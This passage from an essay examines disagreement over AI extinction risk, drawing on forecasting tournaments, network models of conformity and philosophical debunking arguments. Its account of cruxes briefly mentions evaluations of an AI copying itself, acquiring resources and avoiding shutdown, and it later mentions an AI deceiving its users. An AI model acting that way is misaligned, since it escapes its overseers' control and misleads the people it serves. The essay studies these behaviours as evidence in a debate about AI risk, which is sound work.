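Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so an epistemic bubble, in which people don't hear opposing arguments, does not fully explain the disagreement. They differed in how much weight they gave to certain kinds of evidence. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for prediction, and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. This resembles the models in which people share all their evidence but interpret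 it differently because of their background assumptions.

### What they expected to change their minds

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would make the concerned group less worried. Averaged over both possibilities, the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

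Individuals could move further than this. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of turning out positive. The person would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. But the concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI would seek power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities, which is among the easiest things to check, was not a strong crux.

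These answers are also predictions about how people will react, and people may react differently when the time comes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also explains that a conditional forecast does not isolate cause and effect. If METR found that AI could copy itself, other things would probably have changed too, and a higher forecast of catastrophe would partly reflect those other changes.

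One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something new. Each person's inference is reasonable, but information cascades work the same way. If everybody waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a group can keep its opinion even after many members privately doubt it.

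### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the cruxes have a deadline of 2030, so the best evidence so far comes from the 2022 tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

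The pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander reports that earlier that summer, top forecasters had still given this only a 5% chance of happening during the year.

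Todd is a prominent effective altruist, so he belongs to one of the communities in question, but these predictions have dates and results that anyone can check. Some shorter-range forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

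Some worried forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated the speed of progress. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses human abilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Many of their critics, however, had expected far less progress.

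None of this shows whose forecasts of extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Many of those questions were about subjects other than AI, such as climate technology, so a larger set of AI questions might give a different result. Even if it did, someone could predict AI's test scores well and still be wrong about how society would respond to powerful AI. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. AI's abilities have grown faster than the sceptics expected, but its economic effects have not yet contradicted their assumption that the world changes slowly.

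## Can network structure show that a belief about AI risk is mistaken?

Since nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, sceptics may look instead at how people came to believe it. Philosophers call an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how someone acquired it a debunking argument. A version based on network models has three steps:

1. The community most worried about AI risk is tightly knit.
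2. Tightly knit communities can settle on a false belief, even if their members are honest and competent.
3. Therefore, the community's belief in AI risk is unjustified.

Even a sound argument of this kind would not show that the belief is false. Someone who is sure that a fair coin will land heads has an unjustified belief, but will be right half the time.

The third step also doesn't follow from the first two, because every community *can* settle on a false belief. In Zollman's simulations, ten agents connected in a cycle, the most reliable of his three standard networks, still chose the worse option in about 3% of runs. If the mere possibility of error made a belief unjustified, no group could justifiably believe anything. For the argument to work, its second step would have to be that communities like this one *probably* settle on false beliefs, or at least that they would believe in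 AI risk whether or not it was real.

Zollman's results don't support that stronger claim, even in the conditions where dense links do the most harm. When option B was better, ten agents in a complete network wrongly settled on A in about 11% of runs. When B is worse, they always end up using A. An observer who finds them all using A should therefore multiply the odds that A is better by 1/0.11, or about 9. For a cycle, the factor would be 1/0.03, or about 33. Agreement in the complete network is weaker evidence than agreement in the cycle, but still good evidence that A is better.

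### What a model can show about real communities

Rosenstock and colleagues distinguish two uses of a model. A how-possibly model shows that something can happen. For example, the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people could not give words meanings without already having linguistic conventions. Brian Skyrms answered with models in which signals acquire conventional meanings through simple learning or evolution. One working model was enough to refute the claim of impossibility, however unusual its conditions were.

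A how-potentially model describes something that might happen in real communities, which gives researchers a reason to look for it there. Rosenstock and colleagues put Zollman's simulations in this category. They think the reason to look is strongest when a result still holds after the model is changed, or when there is good reason to believe real communities meet its conditions. They call the match between these models and the world "loose at best", and their own findings made them less confident that the Zollman effect is common in real communities.

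Neither kind of model can establish the "probably" that the debunking argument needs. A how-possibly model refutes the claim that honest, competent people could never agree on something false. A how-potentially model is a reason to investigate the AI safety community, but the verdict would have to come from the investigation.

Some philosophers doubt that the simulations offer even this much. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that calling the simulations how-possibly explanations does not make them more informative about real science. They cite a joke model by Pfleiderer in which people should drink all day, because it leaves out liver disease, job loss and every other harm from alcohol. That result follows from the model's assumptions but tells us nothing about what drinking actually does.

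Frey and Šešelja think simulations can provide evidence about real science if their results hold both when modellers vary the parameter values, as Rosenstock and colleagues did, and when they replace unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, they made Zollman's model more realistic by changing how it represents the success of theories, the interaction between scientists and the way scientists choose what to work on. They concluded that the effect of connectivity depends heavily on context. In some typical cases of difficult research, the Zollman effect did not appear.

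Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, calls the explanations from untested models "epistemically opaque". Such explanations identify a possible cause but leave unclear when it would operate. The second step of the debunking argument has the same weakness, because it leaves open which tightly knit communities go wrong.

Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman defend simpler models, arguing that a model built only to illustrate a possibility may not need such tests. Šešelja also accepts that highly abstract models can give insight into theoretical questions about scientific rationality. Both defences are reasonable, but neither justifies using an untested model to judge a particular community.

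### What a consensus is worth

The models do support the more modest argument that agreement is better evidence in some communities than in others. This matters because many people base their opinions about AI risk partly on what well-informed people seem to agree on. Weatherall and O'Connor's conformity model, in which agents choose actions partly to match their neighbours, can illustrate how large the difference might be.

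Suppose an observer learns that everyone in a group has chosen option X. To judge how strongly this supports X, the observer must compare how likely the group was to choose X if X is the better option with how likely it was to do so if X is the worse one. In the model, agents start equally uncertain about both options, so neither has an advantage apart from its true success rate. The observer can therefore use the share of groups that chose the better option as an estimate of the first probability, and the share that chose the worse option as an estimate of the second.

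At the very low conformity level of k = 0.0005, 96% of groups chose correctly and 4% chose wrongly, so a group's agreement on X multiplies the odds that X is better by 96/4, or 24. At k = 0.1, the figures were 55% and 44%, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.25. The table shows how this changes the estimate of an observer who initially gave X a 10% chance of being better, and also includes the cycle and wheel networks.

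| Network and conformity | Groups that chose correctly | Odds multiply by | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, k = 0.0005 | 96% | 24 | 73% |
| Random, k = 0.1 | 55% | 1.25 | 12% |
| Cycle, k = 0.1 | 87% | 6.7 | 43% |
| Wheel, k = 0.1 | 57% | 1.3 | 13% |

The first two rows use the same kind of network, but agreement is strong evidence in one and almost no evidence in the other. The last two rows have the same level of conformity but different networks, and the strength of the evidence again differs greatly. An observer who knows only who is connected to whom therefore can't tell how strong the evidence from a group's agreement is.

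Conformity makes a consensus weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence for the opposite conclusion. If agents cared only about matching one another, they would choose the better option half the time, so their agreement on an option wouldn't change the odds that it is the better one. Weatherall and O'Connor expect agents to succeed at least half the time in any network where the group can't split permanently.

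Suppose someone studies AI risk independently and reaches a credence of 60%, then raises it to 97% on learning that a seemingly nonconformist group agrees. If the group turns out to be highly conformist, that person should drop to 65%, but not below the original 60%. Someone who started at 10% and had no other reason for concern should drop to about 12%, so the debunking argument removes most of their case for worrying.

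A group's agreement counts against a claim only if the group is more likely to accept the claim when it is false than when it is true. For example, a company that knows its product is dangerous may have more reason to pay for reassuring research than one whose product is safe, so its reassurance could be a sign of danger. A critic who treats agreement in the AI safety community as evidence against its beliefs would need to show that the community is also more likely to accept those beliefs if they are false, and conformity alone doesn't show this.

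### When the observer doesn't know how conformist a group is

An observer can usually only guess how much a group's members conform. Suppose the two conformity levels in the first two rows of the table are equally likely. On average, a group then chooses X 75.5% of the time if X is better and 24% of the time if it is worse. A group's choice of X therefore multiplies the odds that X is better by about 3.1, which raises a credence of 10% to 26%.

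The agreement is also evidence about the group itself. Two observers who start with the same opinion of the group and see the same agreement can draw different conclusions about it. One who gave X a 10% chance should now be 77% confident that the group is highly conformist, because that would help to explain why it chose such an unpromising option. One who gave X a 90% chance should be only 38% confident.

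People who doubt AI risk may have some reason to suspect groupthink among those who believe in it, while believers have less reason to. But if sceptics suspect groupthink only because the belief seems implausible, using that suspicion as a further reason to reject the belief would count their original doubt twice. They would need separate evidence of conformity.

### Why these numbers are only an illustration

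Nobody has measured the conformity parameter for AI safety researchers or their critics. The figures come from one group size and one gap between the options. The model's agents can also run repeated trials, which people judging the risk of extinction cannot do.

Two further assumptions affect the calculation. Within each simulation, all the agents are equally conformist, but a real field contains both independent thinkers and people who follow them. The agents also start with random beliefs, so a false option has no special appeal. A real community may attract people who already find a claim exciting or frightening, so a false claim could start with an advantage.

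Weatherall and O'Connor urge caution because many of their results change with the settings and the network. They are more confident in the general finding that conformity makes groups less accurate, which held for almost all the settings and networks they tried. It is therefore reasonable to give less weight to a consensus after learning that its members are under strong pressure to agree, though the model can't be used to calculate how much less.

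### When the origin of a belief should matter

Philosophers have asked more generally when learning where a belief came from should make someone less confident in it. Sometimes a belief's origin is a good reason to hold it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy after remembering that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports the belief. Likewise, if an AI researcher began to worry after colleagues showed her a well-designed experiment, her social circle led her to the belief by giving her evidence.

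The harder cases involve irrelevant influences, which Vavova (2016) defines as things that affected a person's belief but have no bearing on whether it is true. For example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that depend on facts about the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen seemed to accept the distinction because he had chosen Oxford, and that choice was no evidence for it.

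Influences like this affect almost everything people believe, so they can't all be reasons to give up a belief. To separate harmless cases from worrying ones, Vavova describes an experiment in which volunteers watch a short video and then read data about whether pet therapy helps chronically ill patients. One volunteer finds the data convincing. The experimenters then reveal that hidden images in the video had primed half the volunteers to interpret the data in a particular way, and that all the primed volunteers had found it convincing.

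The volunteer should now be less confident, because they had a 50% chance of being in the primed group. The experimenter knows that somebody might have primed her too, but she has no reason to think anyone did, so she can keep her opinion. People should change their minds when they have evidence that an error is likely, not merely because one is possible.

A how-possibly model shows only that an error is possible, so it puts a member of the AI safety community in the experimenter's position. Evidence that people in the community copy one another's estimates or hide their doubts would put that member in the volunteer's position.

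Vavova concludes that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. The volunteer can't dismiss the warning by saying that the data were convincing, because the priming would have made them seem so. Similarly, a researcher who learns that her colleagues have put strong pressure on her judgement can't dismiss the problem just because their arguments still seem good to her.

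Under the principle, a researcher may trust her judgement about AI risk until she has positive evidence that it has gone wrong. She does not have to prove first that her judgement is reliable. White objected that requiring people to prove their reliability before believing anything would lead to general scepticism, because nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them. Vavova agrees that this requirement would be too strict.

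According to Vavova, White also thought that irrelevant influences matter only because they reveal other problems, such as disagreement among equally capable people. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, people would have reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed. If this is right, a community can't answer evidence of conformity by pointing out that all its members agree.

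*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes intermediate "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks a person in a gray case still has reason to act on the worry. For example, someone who learned about AI risk mainly from friends might ask an informed critic to go through the argument before basing a career decision on it.

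### Can people simply assess the arguments?

A natural reply to any debunking argument is that people should examine the reasons for a belief and ignore who holds it. This is usually better than guessing at the quality of an argument from its supporters' social ties. If an experiment shows that an AI system deceives its users, for example, another laboratory can repeat it, and the experimenters' friendships make no difference to the result. Even a completely successful debunking argument would not refute the experiment's results.

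This reply is weaker when people have to judge arguments they can't test. Suppose a case for AI risk has five steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the previous steps are, should give the conclusion 33%. If hearing friends treat the steps as obvious raises each figure to 90%, the conclusion rises to 59%. None of the changes looks unreasonable, so the person may not notice how much their friends have influenced their conclusion.

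Social influence can distort opinion even when people judge every argument correctly. Suppose there are ten arguments for a claim and ten against it, and each one multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so that all twenty cancel out. Someone who starts at 50% and hears eight arguments for the claim and two against it from friends would move to 92%. Checking those ten arguments again would not reveal a mistake, because the distortion comes from the eight opposing arguments that person hasn't heard.

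The remedy is to look for missing arguments and ask people from outside the group to assess the important steps. The AI safety community knows many of the objections to its central claims, so the second example may fit some of its newer members better than its experienced researchers. The first example is more relevant to experienced researchers, because a person can know every objection and still underestimate some.

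### The same argument against sceptics

People who dismiss AI risk also have colleagues, friends and reputations to protect. If a researcher dismissed the subject because everyone in her department considered it fringe, her opinion is open to the same debunking argument as the opinions of worried researchers. So is the opinion of someone at an AI company who finds optimism easier to express than concern. Social pressure on either group does not show whether AI is dangerous.

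Applying the argument to only one side can have a large effect. Suppose an observer initially gives a claim a 50% probability, and two separate groups reach opposite conclusions about it. The table uses the factors from the conformity model.

| Factor for the group that accepts the claim | Factor for the group that rejects it | Observer's credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 24 | 5% |
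| 24 | 1.25 | 95% |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |

An observer who discounts only the believers ends up at 5%, and one who discounts only the sceptics ends up at 95%. If both groups are equally conformist, their opinions cancel out, and the observer has to look for other evidence. A critic who wants to use network structure against one side therefore needs to compare how conformist the two sides are.

Such a comparison does not require deciding first who is right. Vavova suggests that Cohen might have been entitled to keep his belief if Harvard's leading philosopher had been much more charismatic than Oxford's, because he would then have had reason to suspect that Harvard students were more likely to follow their teacher uncritically. An observer of the AI debate could similarly ask which community defers more to a few leading figures, or makes it harder to disagree.

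Sceptics may answer that the two sides are not equivalent because a prediction of extinction needs more support than a denial of it. That is a reason to start with a low credence, such as the 10% in the earlier example, and someone who starts there needs strong evidence to become worried. But it doesn't make the sceptics' agreement more reliable.

### What would make the argument strong

With better evidence, a critic could replace the original argument with this one:

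1. The AI safety community would probably have come to believe in a high risk even if the risk were low.
2. Some people's confidence depends on that community's agreement.
3. Those people should therefore give up the confidence that its agreement added.

This argument is much better than the original, and its conclusion is more limited. But its first step is hard to support. Co-authorship figures and shared funding show that people had opportunities to influence one another, not what the community would have believed if the risk were low.

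| Evidence to collect | Debunking argument is stronger if | It is weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous and public estimates of the risk | People privately give much lower figures | The two sets of figures match |
| Members' opinions before and after they join | They move towards the group's view without learning anything new | They already held the view or can name the evidence that changed it |
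| Reactions to reassuring experiments | Estimates stay the same whatever the experiments find | Estimates fall when dangers fail to appear |
| Opinions of outsiders who study the same arguments | Few find them convincing | They reach similar conclusions |
| Record on related questions with known answers | The group's errors are mostly on the side of alarm | It does as well as comparable outsiders |

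The evidence so far on the last two rows is mixed. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study stayed sceptical after long discussion, which gives the critic some support, but the institute had picked them for their strong disagreement. Some worried forecasters have expected too much progress in AI, and superforecasters have expected too little.

An experiment could provide better evidence about the second row. The MATS training programme could ask all its applicants for their estimates of AI risk, then choose by lottery among those who narrowly qualified. Everyone in the lottery would receive the same reading list, but only the winners would join the programme. If the winners were much more worried than the losers a year later, their contact with the community would be the likely cause. The researchers would still need to ask what had changed their minds, since colleagues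 can provide good explanations as well as social pressure. Laboratories whose members mostly dismiss AI risk could run the same experiment with their applicants.
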